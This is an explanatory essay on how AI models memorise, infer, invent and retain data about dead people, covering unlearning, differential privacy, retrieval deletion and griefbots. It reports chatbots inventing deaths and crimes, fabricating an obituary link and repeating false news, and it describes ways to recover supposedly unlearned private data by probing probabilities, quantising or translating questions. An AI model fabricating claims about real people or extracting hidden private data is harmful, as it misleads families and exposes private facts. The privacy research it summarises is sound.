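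This is the nearest thing to direct evidence that a model can memorise bereavement data. The evidence is only two items, from a sample chosen because it overlapped with the training records, so we can't use it to estimate how often this happens. But it shows that software that removes only names and dates would leave such a sentence in.

After fine-tuning, the share of the model's outputs that contained a run of 30 tokens from the original record rose from 2.3% with a 50-token prompt to 28% with a 500-token prompt. Some of these matches are standard hospital phrasing. Llama 3 without the fine-tuning also matched 7% of the time with the longer prompt, although it had presumably never seen the records. Obituaries have many stock phrases too, so a test that counted "passed away peacefully surrounded by her loving family" as memorised text would exaggerate the problem. A fair test would need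 to include a comparison with obituaries that the model had not seen.

Li and colleagues also found that memorisation had risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the records, while the closely related medical model they tracked kept getting better at diagnosis until the seventh. A hospital that wanted the most accurate model would therefore have accepted a good deal of memorisation.

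### Diagnoses a model can work out

Suppose Anna's obituary had said that she died "after a long illness" and asked for donations to a breast cancer charity. A model, like any reader, could conclude that she had breast cancer without having seen any other record of her. If a young man's obituary said that he "died suddenly at home" and asked for donations to a suicide prevention charity, the same reasoning might reveal a suicide that his family had chosen not to mention. A model can draw such conclusions without having memorised the private fact, but nobody seems to have tested how often models do so from death notices.

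Researchers who study health-record models have had to separate inference from memorisation. These models learn from sequences of codes for diagnoses, drugs and test results, and predict which codes will come next. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a 36-year-old patient. If the record shows weight loss and a cough, the model should suggest tuberculosis. If it shows only high blood pressure and knee pain, and the model suggests tuberculosis because the patient's training record included that diagnosis, it has revealed private information that it memorised.

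Researchers took a model trained on MIMIC, removed the sensitive diagnosis from each patient's record, gave the model part of what remained and generated many possible continuations. When they gave it only basic facts such as age and sex, the model flagged no patients. When they gave it the first 50 codes, it predicted a mental health condition in more than 30% of the continuations for 202 patients, and that prediction was correct for 72% of them.

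Many of these predictions may have been sound medical inferences. In one case, the model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of a type of immune cell, which is a reasonable clue. In another, it predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of the continuations for a 48-year-old with a history of falls who had been taken to the emergency department and soon discharged. The record contained little else and gave no obvious reason for the prediction, so the researchers flagged the case for further testing.

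Whether a model memorised a diagnosis or guessed it matters a great deal for the remedy, though it may not matter much to the person whose diagnosis comes out. Deleting Anna's records from the training data can't stop a model from making a correct guess about her based on what it learned from other patients. Nor can it stop a model from inferring her sister's risk, which it could do from any prompt that names Anna's gene.

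Inference from conversations seems harder. Wei and colleagues inserted chats by invented users into their training data and asked the models to pick the right description of a user from ten options. Given only the username, the models did little better than chance. When they were given a description and had to identify the username, their best result was 34%, for chats that appeared 64 times. Anna's real chats about pain relief would reveal far more than these short exchanges, but would also appear far less often.

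### Invented diagnoses and invented deaths

A model can also attach a condition to a patient who never had it. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, trained a model on the MIMIC records of 228,508 patients. They gave it just enough of each patient's history to single that patient out and generated 20 continuations. Among patients with depression, the diagnosis appeared in 16.4% of continuations for those whose records were in the training data and 16.8% for those whose records were not, so training on a patient's record did not detectably increase how often the model produced the diagnosis.

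For patients with no depression diagnosis at all, 11% to 12% of the continuations still included one. About 12% of all the patients in the database had the diagnosis. Putting these figures together gives a rough idea of what a single continuation is worth as evidence:

(0.123 × 0.164) ÷ (0.123 × 0.164 + 0.877 × 0.110) ≈ 0.17

When the model attributes depression to a patient, the probability that the patient has that diagnosis therefore rises only from about 12% to 17%. A relative who treated such output as a leaked record would be wrong roughly five times out of six. This calculation assumes that the tested patients are typical, which they may not be.

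Stibbe and colleagues also tested for memorisation that could not be confused with medical knowledge. They trained a second model after adding a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's record. Because the label was unrelated to health, the model could do better than guessing only by memorising it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.549 for patients in the training data. A model they deliberately overtrained on 1,000 patients scored 1.000, which shows that the test can detect strong memorisation.

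This result is much more reassuring than the one from Yale, but both can be right. Stibbe and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on coded records from many patients, while the Yale model was far bigger and learned from free text about fewer people. Stibbe and colleagues also used short prompts, and they say the depression code often comes too late in a record for the test to reach it. Neither they nor Tonekaboni and colleagues appear to have reported separate results for patients who had died.

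In early 2023 Alexander Hanff, a privacy specialist, asked ChatGPT about himself. It gave some accurate details of his career but falsely said that he had died in 2019. When he asked for evidence, it gave him links to a nonexistent obituary in the *Guardian*.

In another case, ChatGPT described a living father, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, as the murderer of two of his sons. Nobody had died, and Holmen had never been accused of a crime. But the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, which made the rest more believable. The privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on his behalf in March 2025. OpenAI said the complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT from before the company added web search.

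Web access does not reliably solve the problem, particularly just after a death. When a gunman killed the American activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok wrote in some answers that he had survived and that the video of the shooting was an edited joke. Grok could draw on posts from the social network X, where jokes and false reports were circulating alongside the news.

These are individual incidents, so an error rate can't be calculated from them, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes. Hanff and Holmen could object that they and their families were alive. If a chatbot invented an account of how Anna died, her sister might be the only person able to correct it, and she would first have to come across it.

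False reports can also get into training data. After Beth Mazur, an American campaigner for people with chronic illness, died in December 2023, websites published what looked like machine-written obituaries to attract people searching for her name. Some of them reported that her partner, the journalist Brian Vastag, had died too. If a crawler collects such pages for the next model, the training data will contain several slightly different versions of the same false report.

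## Can a dead person's data be kept out of a model or removed later?

Anna's data is easiest to keep out of a model before training, while it is still in pages that a developer can delete. After training, the developer has to change the model's weights, and nobody can reliably prove that a particular fact has been removed from them. But deleting the pages before training requires finding them among billions, most of which give no sign of whether the person they describe is alive.

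### Leaving pages out

An opt-out signal can stop a crawler from copying a page. A website's owner can use robots.txt to tell particular AI companies' crawlers not to copy its pages, but companies can ignore this file, as France's national library may. Only the owner can edit it, so Anna's sister would have to persuade the owners of twelve sites to change their settings. This would not affect copies that companies already hold.

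A developer can also filter pages after collecting them. The usual tool is a classifier, a small model that learns from examples of what to remove, such as obituaries, condolences and patients' blogs. It scores each page, and the developer removes those above a chosen threshold. Because memorial pages are rare, even a good classifier can remove mostly the wrong pages. Suppose one page in 1,000 is a memorial page, and the classifier catches 95% of those but flags 1% of everything else. Out of a million pages, it would remove 950 memorial pages and 9,990 others, and miss 50 memorial pages. The 9,990 would probably include biographies, histories of epidemics and advice for cancer patients. A higher threshold would keep more of these pages but also more obituaries.

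Google filters some personal and sensitive information out of the training data for its Gemma models (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, *VaultGemma*, 2025). In a test, Gemma 2 still reproduced a measurable amount of its training text, so filtering alone didn't prevent memorisation. The test covered text of every kind, so it doesn't show how much personal information got past the filters.

Removing names while keeping the rest of the text suits hospital notes better than web pages, because a model trained on web pages without names couldn't answer questions such as who wrote *Hamlet*. The remaining details can also still identify someone, which is the weakness the Icelandic judges saw in the planned national database.

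Deduplication reduces how often a model sees the same text. For exact copies, software computes a short code from each page's text and keeps one page per code. For near-copies, it splits each page into short overlapping runs of words and divides the number of runs that two pages share by the number that appear on either page:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

Suppose two sites print the same obituary, which contains 200 runs, and each adds 100 runs of its own condolences and adverts. They share 200 runs out of 400, so the score is 0.5. A developer who removes pages that score above 0.8 would keep both. A threshold low enough to catch them might also remove notices for different people who had the same undertaker and stock phrases.

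Even perfect deduplication leaves one copy of the obituary and every post in which Anna described her illness in different words. Developers also add copies back on purpose. For VaultGemma, Google drew more heavily on some sources than others and could include the same document up to seven times.

### Looking for the dead in a register

A developer could instead extract the names on each page and look them up in a register of deaths. France's open file of about 27 million deaths is about as convenient as such a register can be because, as CNIL notes, other software can query it automatically. The file lists each person's names, sex, and dates and places of birth and death.

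Web pages rarely give that much information. A blog may contain only a first name, and a common French name can belong to thousands of people, living and dead. A date of birth helps, but it doesn't always identify the person. Suppose 2,000 people in the file have the same name, with birth dates spread evenly over 80 years, or about 29,200 days. A living person with that name, born in the same period, would have about a 7% chance of sharing a birth date with at least one of them.

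The file is also never complete. Some deaths reach the statistics bureau late and appear in a later month's file, so a developer who checks in June may miss someone who died in March. The file includes deaths abroad, but only those reported to the bureau. To check for people from other countries, the developer would need those countries' registers, which many governments don't publish. The United States restricts access to entries in its main death file for three years after a death, which is when a family is most likely to want protection.

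A correct match would still show only that somebody is dead. The French file lists presidents and singers as well as private people, so a developer who removed every page about anyone in it would lose much of modern French history. The public search engine built on the file links some entries to information about public figures. A developer could use those links to exempt public figures from removal, but this would also exempt their medical histories. A register seems more useful for checking one family's request than for filtering a whole web crawl.

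### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits the effect of every record on a model, so the developer doesn't need to know which records concern the dead. The definition compares two training sets, D and D′, that differ in a single record:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M is the training procedure, which involves random choices. S is any set of models it might produce, such as all those that would name Anna's hospice when asked. ε limits how much one record can change the probability of getting a model in S, and δ is a small allowance for exceeding that limit. If ε is 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so adding Anna's record could raise a one-in-a-million chance to at most about 7.4 in a million, plus δ.

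To do this, the software calculates how each record alone would change the weights and shrinks any change above a fixed size. It then sums the changes from a large batch of records and adds random noise to obscure the effect of any single record. VaultGemma's training used batches of about 518,000 records.

The guarantee weakens quickly when a text has copies. Suppose D contains *k* copies of Anna's obituary and D′ contains none. To get from one to the other, we remove one copy at a time, and each removal multiplies the limit by e^ε again. After *k* removals the exponent is *k*ε:

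Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^(*k*ε) Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ(e^(*k*ε) − 1) ÷ (e^ε − 1)

The table applies this to a result that would have a one-in-a-million chance without the obituary. It uses Google's values for VaultGemma, ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

| Copies | Exponent | Multiplier | Highest chance the guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 | 0.0007% |
| 3 | 6 | 403 | 0.04% |
| 6 | 12 | About 163,000 | 16% |
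| 7 | 14 | About 1.2 million | 100% |
| 12 | 24 | About 26 billion | 100% |

The twelve copies of Anna's obituary therefore have almost no guaranteed protection. The guarantee's second term alone has grown from about one in nine billion to 46%.

Google's guarantee for VaultGemma covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not one person or one document, and Google counts repeated sequences as separate records. A document that Google included seven times could therefore have an exponent of 14, not counting copies on other websites. Anna's blog would also fill many sequences, each with its own exponent.

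These figures are worst cases, and actual leakage may be far lower. When Sinha and colleagues ran the standard 50-token test on about a million training passages, VaultGemma reproduced none of them, even approximately. They didn't report a separate result for passages with many copies, the relevant test for an obituary.

### What it costs in accuracy

VaultGemma answered 11% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, compared with 40% for Gemma 3, a model of the same size without this protection. On a set of easy science questions, the scores were 52% and 71%. Google likens VaultGemma's performance to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Part of the gap may come from Gemma 3's newer design.

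Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that private training also increases false claims in models' output. They had models write Wikipedia articles from a title and used software to check each claim against the real article. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% of Gemma 3's. A larger Gemma 2 model trained on the same data as VaultGemma did about as well as Gemma 3, so Gemma 3's newer design probably doesn't explain the gap. The software's checks were imperfect, but people who checked a sample from a related experiment also found more unsupported claims in the privately trained model's output.

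In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained a small model on the capitals of invented countries. Without privacy protection, it learned facts that appeared only once in each of 15 passes through the data. With ε at 13 or below, it learned none, not even those that appeared 60 times per pass (900 times in all). This suggests that a privately trained model might not learn Anna's hospice from twelve obituaries, although the mathematical guarantee doesn't rule it out. But the noise doesn't train a model to decline questions it can't answer correctly. If asked how Anna died, it might invent an illness, which her family could find as upsetting as having the real one revealed.

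### Making a trained model forget

The surest way to remove Anna's data from a finished model is to delete it from the training set and retrain the model from scratch. Retraining for every request would be far too expensive, but a developer can leave her data out of the next model with little extra work. Retraining only the last stage isn't enough. Jang (2026) tested image classifiers in *Suppression or Deletion* and could restore much of the removed information even after they were retrained from an existing pretrained model.

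An output filter is much cheaper. It blocks answers that contain a listed name or passage. It doesn't change the model's weights, so it offers no protection once the developer has published the model for download. It also affects other people with the same name. In late 2024, ChatGPT stopped whenever an answer would have included the name David Mayer, which many people share. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake.

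Unlearning is an attempt to change a model's weights so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the data. The simplest version, gradient ascent, reverses training by making the unwanted text less probable at every step. It has no natural stopping point, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) showed in *Negative Preference Optimization* that the model soon produces gibberish on every subject. Their method makes smaller changes to the weights as the unwanted text becomes less probable.

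To use it on Anna, a developer would first write a forget set, for example questions about her illness with the answers the model gives now. The developer would also collect a retain set of text the model should still handle well, and save a frozen copy of the original model. For each answer in the forget set, the software divides the probability that the changing model gives it by the probability that the frozen copy gives it. This ratio, *r*, starts at 1. The software then adjusts the weights to reduce the average of:

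(2 ÷ β) × log(1 + *r*^β)

The developer chooses β, which controls how soon the process slows down. If β is 1, the first step lowers an unwanted answer's probability as strongly as gradient ascent would. Once the answer is a hundred times less probable than it was at the start, the effect has fallen to about 2% of that strength, so further training changes it little. The developer usually adds ordinary training on the retain set to protect the model's other abilities, and stops when the model no longer gives the unwanted answers.

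Zhang and colleagues tested their method for removing data from a trained model on biographies of 200 invented authors. Earlier methods struggled to remove a tenth of the authors without ruining the model, but theirs gave reasonable results when removing half.

### Gone or only hidden?

A model that no longer names Anna's illness may still hold the information. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained models on the birth years, blood types, postcodes and social insurance numbers of 400 invented people, then applied five unlearning methods to the data of a few of them. After one form of gradient ascent, a model asked for a postcode produced nonsense. But when the researchers considered only letters and digits and took the *least* probable one at each position, they recovered about 97% of the unlearned postcodes.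 The method had made the correct characters the least probable ones, so anyone who knew how it worked could recover them.

Another method trained the model to answer "I don't know". Its average error for birth years was 0.82, on a scale where 0 means an exact answer. The error fell to 0.03 when the researchers limited the model's choices to digits that could form a plausible year. Zhang and colleagues' method protected the data better, but a longer search still got closer to the right postcodes than random guessing did. The same treatment recovered nothing from a model that had never been trained on the data, so the results weren't just lucky guesses.

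The postcode test covered only five people, and the researchers needed access to the model's internal probabilities. A chatbot user usually doesn't have this access, but anyone who downloads an open model does. Comparing a model's weights before and after unlearning can also reveal what the developer removed, according to *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026). If Anna's sister won a public order against an open model, anyone who kept the old version could compare it with the new one.

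Other evaluations mostly agree. In 2025, researchers showed that saving an unlearned model's weights at lower precision could bring back some of the removed knowledge, though Hu and colleagues found that this alone recovered little private information. Most of the twelve methods Jang tested on image classifiers hid information without deleting it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites several studies in which unlearned language models leaked information when somebody rephrased or translated a question. For example, a model that refuses to answer an English question about how Anna died might answer the same question in French.

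A method can also remove too much. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, argue that common tests miss both incomplete and excessive removal because they include too few rewordings of the forgotten facts and too few questions about related facts. Existing methods improved substantially with more varied training material, so some of the failures may be fixable. For Anna, a fair test would include questions about her illness worded in many ways, and would check that the model can still answer questions about the disease, the hospice and other people with her name.

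### Deleting from a retrieval store

Deletion looks much simpler in a retrieval store, because an operator can find Anna's messages and delete them, but the system may have made other data from them. Xu and colleagues list the passages it splits each document into, the numerical codes it uses for searching, the index, and cached answers. Backups can restore any of these later.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, hid invented codes in users' chat histories and had a system summarize those histories. After deleting the original messages, they could still recover the code from a summary in about 20% of cases, the same as if they had deleted nothing. When they also deleted the affected summaries, rewrote them or blacked out the code, they recovered none. Xu and colleagues, who seem to describe an earlier version of this experiment,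 report a recovery rate of about 10% for rewritten summaries, so deleting the summaries may be safer than rewriting them.

*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test, in which a single question recovered the deleted secret about two thirds of the time. The rate was higher than in Chen and colleagues' test, probably because the summaries copied the messages word for word, whereas Chen and colleagues' summaries had already dropped many of the codes. Even when the full secret was deleted and only its separate parts and the rule for joining them remained, three models rebuilt it in 62% to 99% of cases. Again, the researchers recovered nothing once they had removed or rebuilt every summary that drew on the deleted message.

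These results are much more encouraging than those for weights because a known procedure worked. The procedure requires the operator to record which summaries came from which messages, and both teams had complete records. They also searched only for exact codes. Such a search would miss a summary saying that Anna "worried about passing something on to her family", which her sister would understand even though it mentions no code or gene.

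### Who may ask for deletion?

A platform where Anna had an account can check her death certificate against the name and birth date on file. A company that only crawled her blog has no such record, so her sister would also have to show that the woman on the certificate wrote the blog. In England a death certificate states the cause of death, so her sister might have to send the company Anna's diagnosis to have it removed.

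The company would then need proof of her authority. An executor can show a court document, but a sister who isn't the executor may have only a birth certificate and her word. False requests can do lasting damage. Somebody could have a living person's history erased, and Xu and colleagues warn that a malicious requester can supply examples that make unlearning harm the rest of the model. A careful company would therefore write the forget set itself, but its staff would then have to know exactly what the family wanted to hide.

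Relatives may disagree, as the child and the partner did in the Reddit posts about closing an account. Deletion can't be undone, so it makes sense for a company to stop using the data at once but keep it until the relatives settle the matter or a court decides. This would not satisfy a daughter who wants to read her mother's messages now, but the messages would still exist if she wins.

Some requests would remove important historical facts from a model. François Mitterrand's family, for example, could have asked a company to remove the fact that he hid his cancer from voters. Gubler's book would still be in libraries, but people who rely on a chatbot for their history would get a false picture and have no reason to check it. The GDPR limits living people's right to erasure where the data is needed for free expression or historical research. A right for the dead should have at least the same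 limits, because the dead can no longer answer questions about the facts.

### A duty to remove influence and a right to delete

van Kempen and colleagues, at the University of California, Irvine, would let people choose whether their proposed duty to delete data and remove its influence applies after death or after a period of inactivity. Somebody, preferably a contact the user named while alive, would first have to verify the death. The researchers admit that it is hard to check over many years whether a person acting for the dead is legitimate. Inactivity is a riskier trigger, because a user who spent a long time in hospital could come back to an empty account.

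The proposal is ambiguous about what companies must remove. Its general principle calls for removing the dead person's influence from AI models, but the more detailed version requires removing that person's influence "on data retrieval". A company can remove the influence on retrieval if it keeps track of its summaries. But no test can yet show that a model has lost information after unlearning, so a company could appear to comply by using a method that only hides it. A workable duty would require the company to delete the data from its stores, keep it out of future training and, in the meantime, block known outputs from existing models. The company would also have to tell the family that the old weights may still contain traces.

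The duty makes most sense for chatbot users, whose accounts a company can identify. It would do little about Anna's obituary, because whoever crawled it had no contract with her and no contact person to ask.

Haneman (2025) proposes a right to delete a dead person's data, aimed at the source material for digital imitations, not the imitations themselves. Peacock explains in *When the Dead Text Back* that a fiduciary, such as an executor, would exercise this right within twelve months. Families could therefore use it only through the fiduciary, whereas French heirs can already object to continued use.

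Haneman mainly argues that American law leaves too much to companies, whose terms of service apply when someone left no instructions. The law also doesn't require platforms to offer permanent deletion. Most Americans die without a will, and Peacock notes that Black Americans and people on low incomes are among those less likely to have one. A right that doesn't depend on advance planning would help them most, provided that someone takes the steps to become the fiduciary.

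The twelve-month limit protects historians from families who change their minds decades later. It offers less protection against a family that wants to hide a relative's crimes, because the family can request deletion in the first week. It is also too short for an executor who finds an old account two years after the funeral. And if a company trains a model in the second month and the request arrives in the tenth, the model has already been trained on the data by the time the company deletes the source. Legislators could prevent this by forbidding companies to train on an account's contents from the day they learn of the death until the twelve months are over. Companies would have to record the date and exclude the account from training, but they wouldn't need to make a model unlearn anything.

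## What do griefbots do with the data they are given?

Suppose Anna's sister exports their message thread, 30,000 messages from eleven years, and uploads it to a griefbot service. The service turns the thread into several new kinds of data, including a description of Anna and a searchable store of passages. These may remain even if the sister later deletes the thread.

### From messages to a persona

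The software first separates Anna's messages from her sister's, since it is supposed to imitate only Anna. But it has to keep the sister's messages, because a reply from Anna such as "Fine, but don't tell Mum" is useless without the question it answers.

The service also needs a persona description, a few hundred words of instructions that the system adds to the model's input in every conversation. It might list Anna's pet names for her sister and her habit of making jokes in hospitals. The sister can write it, or a model can draft it from the messages. Some griefbots need little else. In 2020 Joshua Barbeau used the website Project December to simulate his fiancée, who had died eight years earlier. The site charged $5 and asked for her name, age, hobbies, memories and old text messages, according to the Amsterdam magazine Spiegeloog.

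A few hundred words can't hold eleven years, so a service may add retrieval. It cuts the thread into passages and uses a model to convert each one into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When the sister types a question, the software converts that too and gives each passage a score:

score = (*q* · *p*) ÷ (‖*q*‖ × ‖*p*‖)

Here *q* is the question's vector and *p* is the passage's. The top line multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line corrects for their lengths. A score near 1 means a close match, and a score near 0 means the question and passage have little in common.

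If each passage holds 20 messages, Anna's thread makes 1,500 passages. A system that adds the five best matches to the model's input supplies 100 messages, a third of one per cent of the thread. The model generates whatever else the reply needs. The passages also contain the sister's own messages. If she asks the bot whether Anna was scared, the search may return messages from the night of Anna's scan, when the sister admitted that she had been drinking.

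Fine-tuning is optional. If a developer chooses it, the software arranges the thread in pairs, with the sister's message as the input and Anna's reply as the text to imitate. Developers often train the model to predict only the replies, so that it doesn't learn to write like the sister. The model may still learn the sister's news because Anna repeated it, as in a reply such as "I can't believe he left you by text", which records the sister's break-up.

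A family's data is easier to delete from a model tuned only for them than from a general model. Their model has no other users, so the company can delete it and tune a new one on whatever data the family still wants to include. Developers can save the changes from tuning as a small separate file that works on top of a shared model, so deleting and retuning take little compute. But if the company has also used the family's data to improve the shared model, deleting the family's model doesn't remove the data from the shared one.

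### Voices, faces and new conversations

To clone Anna's voice, software creates a numerical profile from recordings, and a speech generator uses the profile to read new text aloud. A company can delete the recordings but keep the profile, or delete photographs but keep the avatar made from them, so a deletion request should mention both the original material and what was made from it. Clone U Studios, a small provider, lists voice recordings, photographs, video and personal stories among the material it collects for clones, avatars and archives. Home recordings also pick up other people, and the clearest voice in Anna's birthday video may be her niece's.

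The service also stores the new conversations, and some systems extract notes about the sister from them so that the bot can ask a week later how her job interview went. After two years of nightly chats, the company may hold more information about her than about Anna. As the deletion experiments showed, erasing the chats doesn't erase the notes the system made from them.

The company running the bot may pass all this to other companies. The privacy policy of AI Andrew, an avatar of the living computer scientist Andrew Ng, is unusually clear about this. AI Andrew sends users' messages to Google, whose model writes the replies, and to Anthropic, whose model extracts "Insights" in the background. According to the policy, Google's terms forbid training on these messages. A griefbot built the same way would send Anna's words, and her sister's, to two companies that the sister may never have dealt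 with.

The table shows a typical arrangement. Many griefbots use only some of these parts.

| Part | What the company stores | Who can usually read it | What deletion involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploaded thread | Both sisters' messages, with names and times | The uploader and authorised staff | The file and its backups |
| Persona description | Anna's traits, habits and pet names | The same people, and the model supplier | The text and any saved copies |
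| Retrieval store | Passages from the thread and their vectors | Staff, and the model supplier for passages in use | Passages, vectors and cached answers |
| Fine-tuned model | Weights changed by Anna's replies | Nobody directly, but prompts may draw text out | The whole tuned model |
| Voice or face clone | Recordings, pictures and profiles | Staff and any cloning supplier | Originals and profiles |
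| New conversations | The sister's chats and notes on them | The sister, staff and the model supplier | Chats and every note based on them |

### Other people in the thread

Anna and her sister also wrote about people who were not in the conversation, such as a cousin with debts and a friend who had miscarried. If the sister lets the cousin use the griefbot and the cousin asks what Anna really thought of her, the search will probably find the passages about the debts.

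*Generative Ghosts* (Morris and Brubaker, 2024), presented at the CHI conference on human–computer interaction in 2025, classes this as a privacy risk, in which a bot reveals something true that the dead person would have kept quiet. The bot's creator can forbid some disclosures in advance, such as telling a husband about an affair, but it is harder to forbid disclosures of what the model infers. The paper gives the example of a bot that correctly infers, from patterns in the data, the sexual orientation of a dead person who never came out. In Anna's thread, a few nervous messages about job applications might be enough to reveal that she never finished her degree.

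One suggestion is to make different bots for different audiences. A sister could keep a bot built from a whole thread of 30,000 messages and give a cousin another built without the family gossip. Somebody would first have to sort the messages, and searching for the cousin's name would miss those that call her only "you know who".

Leaving information out of the upload is safer. *Remember You* (Li and Lan, 2026), a study of griefbot users in China, describes a woman who said she had entered her grandmother's warm memories, regrets and illnesses but, to protect the people she cared about, nothing that would shame the family. The friend who had the miscarriage would have to rely on Anna's sister to be equally careful.

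The risk grows if strangers can use the bot. After Roman Mazurenko died in an accident, his friend Eugenia Kuyda trained a chatbot on text messages he had sent her and released it through app stores. Morris and Brubaker report that his friends and family had mixed reactions to it.

### Recorded answers and generated ones

Some services replay what a person recorded, while others generate new speech. Families may not notice this difference in an advertisement, but it largely determines what data a company needs and what can go wrong.

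| Service | Material | Who usually supplies it | What the family gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| HereAfter AI | Spoken stories and photographs | The person, while alive | Recordings that match their questions |
| StoryFile | A filmed interview | The person, while alive | Recorded video answers |
| Re;memory, from South Korea | Seven hours of filming and interviews | The person, while alive | An interactive video likeness |
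| Project December | A questionnaire and old messages | A survivor | New text |
| You, Only Virtual | Messages and recordings | The person or a survivor | New text and speech |
| 2wai | A few minutes of video | Whoever makes the avatar | A talking avatar |

HereAfter normally requires the person to record their own memories in its app. Authorised relatives then ask questions aloud and hear answers in the person's actual voice. This settles much of the question of authority, because people know when they are recording memories for an app. Anna made no such recordings before she died, so her sister would have to use a service that accepts material from survivors. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* says such services operate in a grey area, where users upload whatever chat logs they have without clear legal guidelines.

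Some Chinese companies need only a photograph to make a basic avatar, which is a moving, speaking picture of the dead person. By 2024 they were selling these avatars for as little as 20 yuan, about $3. One engineer said he had helped more than 600 families "achieve reunion" for the annual tomb-sweeping festival.

Before uploading the thread anywhere, Anna's sister would want the company to state in writing whether it trains on uploads, whose permission it requires, and what happens if she cancels or the company changes hands. In its *Privacy Policy* (2026), LifeKept, a small life-story app, clearly promises never to train AI on recordings or sell customers' data. But the account belongs to the "Keeper", the relative who sets up the archive and leads the interviews. The person telling the stories is only the "Subject". If the two fall out, the Keeper has operational control over the Subject's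 life story.

### When a service closes

StoryFile's *Terms of Service* give customers 30 days to download their data after their subscription ends, but the company promises only reasonable efforts to make this possible. After that, it "is not obligated to delete your stored data". A family that misses a payment could therefore lose access to a dead father's interview while the company keeps the recording.

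StoryFile filed for bankruptcy protection in 2024. Its chief executive said at the time that the company was setting up a way for families to get their material if it closed. That would help with access, but creditors may want to sell the recordings if they are valuable. A promise never to sell data also protects families less once the company that made it is gone, so they should look for terms that specify what a buyer may do.

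Morris and Brubaker use the term "second death" for the grief that people may feel when a service takes away what they had left of a dead person. This can happen because of an unpaid fee or obsolete software. They expect the loss of a griefbot to hurt more than the loss of an online memorial because people talk to it. A griefbot can also lose access to the model it depends on while the company that runs it stays in business. OpenAI temporarily cut off Project December's access to GPT-3, citing concerns about bots that imitate real people without their consent. Project December now uses its own models.

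If the family had copies of HereAfter's recordings, they could still play them as ordinary sound files. A generated Anna is harder to save because, even if her sister downloaded the thread and the persona description, another model would produce different answers from them, and perhaps a noticeably different Anna.

### Building one on an ordinary chatbot

Many people build griefbots with general chatbots instead of going to a griefbot company. Seventeen of the 26 people Li and Lan interviewed had used Doubao, a chatbot from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Others used DeepSeek or ChatGPT. Some also used platforms that allowed voice cloning to copy a relative's voice from old recordings, which took a lot of time and technical effort.

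A user can make a griefbot just by describing the dead person to a chatbot and asking it to play the part. In van Kempen's test, a user posing as a friend got Replika to imitate a dead person this way. Nobody checks whether the user has a right to the messages they paste in, and the company may not know that a user has made a griefbot. The company's ordinary rules on training and deletion apply, although it wrote them for people asking everyday questions.

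These chatbots also mix the dead person's data with the user's. CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) describes how companies now build products that keep details from people's chats, search histories and social media feeds. If Anna's sister uses the same account for everything, the imitation of Anna might bring up the sister's bank loan, which Anna never heard about. To delete the griefbot, the sister would then have to find which of the account's stored notes came from it. A separate account for the griefbot avoids most of these problems, and the sister can close it without losing anything else.

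### Speaking as Anna or about her

Morris and Brubaker list seven choices that a designer makes, deliberately or not, in creating what they call a generative ghost. Anna could have made hers herself, or her sister could make it after her death. It could have been in use while Anna was alive, perhaps answering her emails. There could be one version or several. It could be limited to what Anna knew when she died, or it could keep learning and changing, so that it would have opinions about the next election. It could have a robot body or an avatar, or exist only as text. A generative ghost could also represent a pet.

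The remaining choice is whether the bot speaks as the dead person, which Morris and Brubaker call reincarnation, or about them, which they call representation. A reincarnation of Anna would write "I miss you", while a representation would write that Anna often talked about missing her sister. Morris and Brubaker think reincarnation makes mourners more likely to come to believe they are talking to the dead person. A bot's name and the way it answers can also show that it isn't the dead person. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, built a chatbot from the writings of his father, Fred. The family calls it "Fredbot", and it answers only in exact quotations from what Fred wrote.

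*Designing Conversations with the Dead* (Manning, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested this choice on 16 people aged 22 to 50. Before an online session, each participant briefly described someone they had lost, including the person's character and way of speaking, but nobody uploaded any messages. They then chatted with both versions for about 20 minutes each, in random order, and talked to the researchers about the experience. A researcher pasted each question into ChatGPT, checked the reply and usually changed little before sending it on, which took 60 to 90 seconds per answer.

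The researchers, who included Brubaker, had expected people to find the experience creepy, one of them told Metzger (2026) in *Artificial resurrection*. Most participants preferred the bot that spoke as the dead person. One said it gave her the closure she badly needed, and another thanked it for keeping her grandmother's promise to visit her after death.

The distinction mattered less than the researchers had planned. Several participants called the third-person narrator "grandma" or "grandpa" as soon as it introduced itself, and kept talking to it as if it were the relative. Nobody made the opposite mistake. If people ignore the framing this easily, a company can't rely on the third person alone to keep mourners aware that they are using software.

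Facts also mattered less than expected. One man stopped believing in his stepfather's bot after it used a greeting his stepfather would never have used, even though it had his stepfather's background right. A woman noticed that her grandmother would have called her "mija" but wouldn't have used the bot's other Spanish endearments. One participant found the third-person version more authentic because the narrator talked at her, as her grandmother always had.

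A short description was enough for these participants to feel close to the dead, and they didn't have to share any private messages. A sister who mainly wants comfort may therefore do nearly as well by typing in Anna's pet names and favourite jokes as by uploading eleven years of messages that contain other people's secrets.

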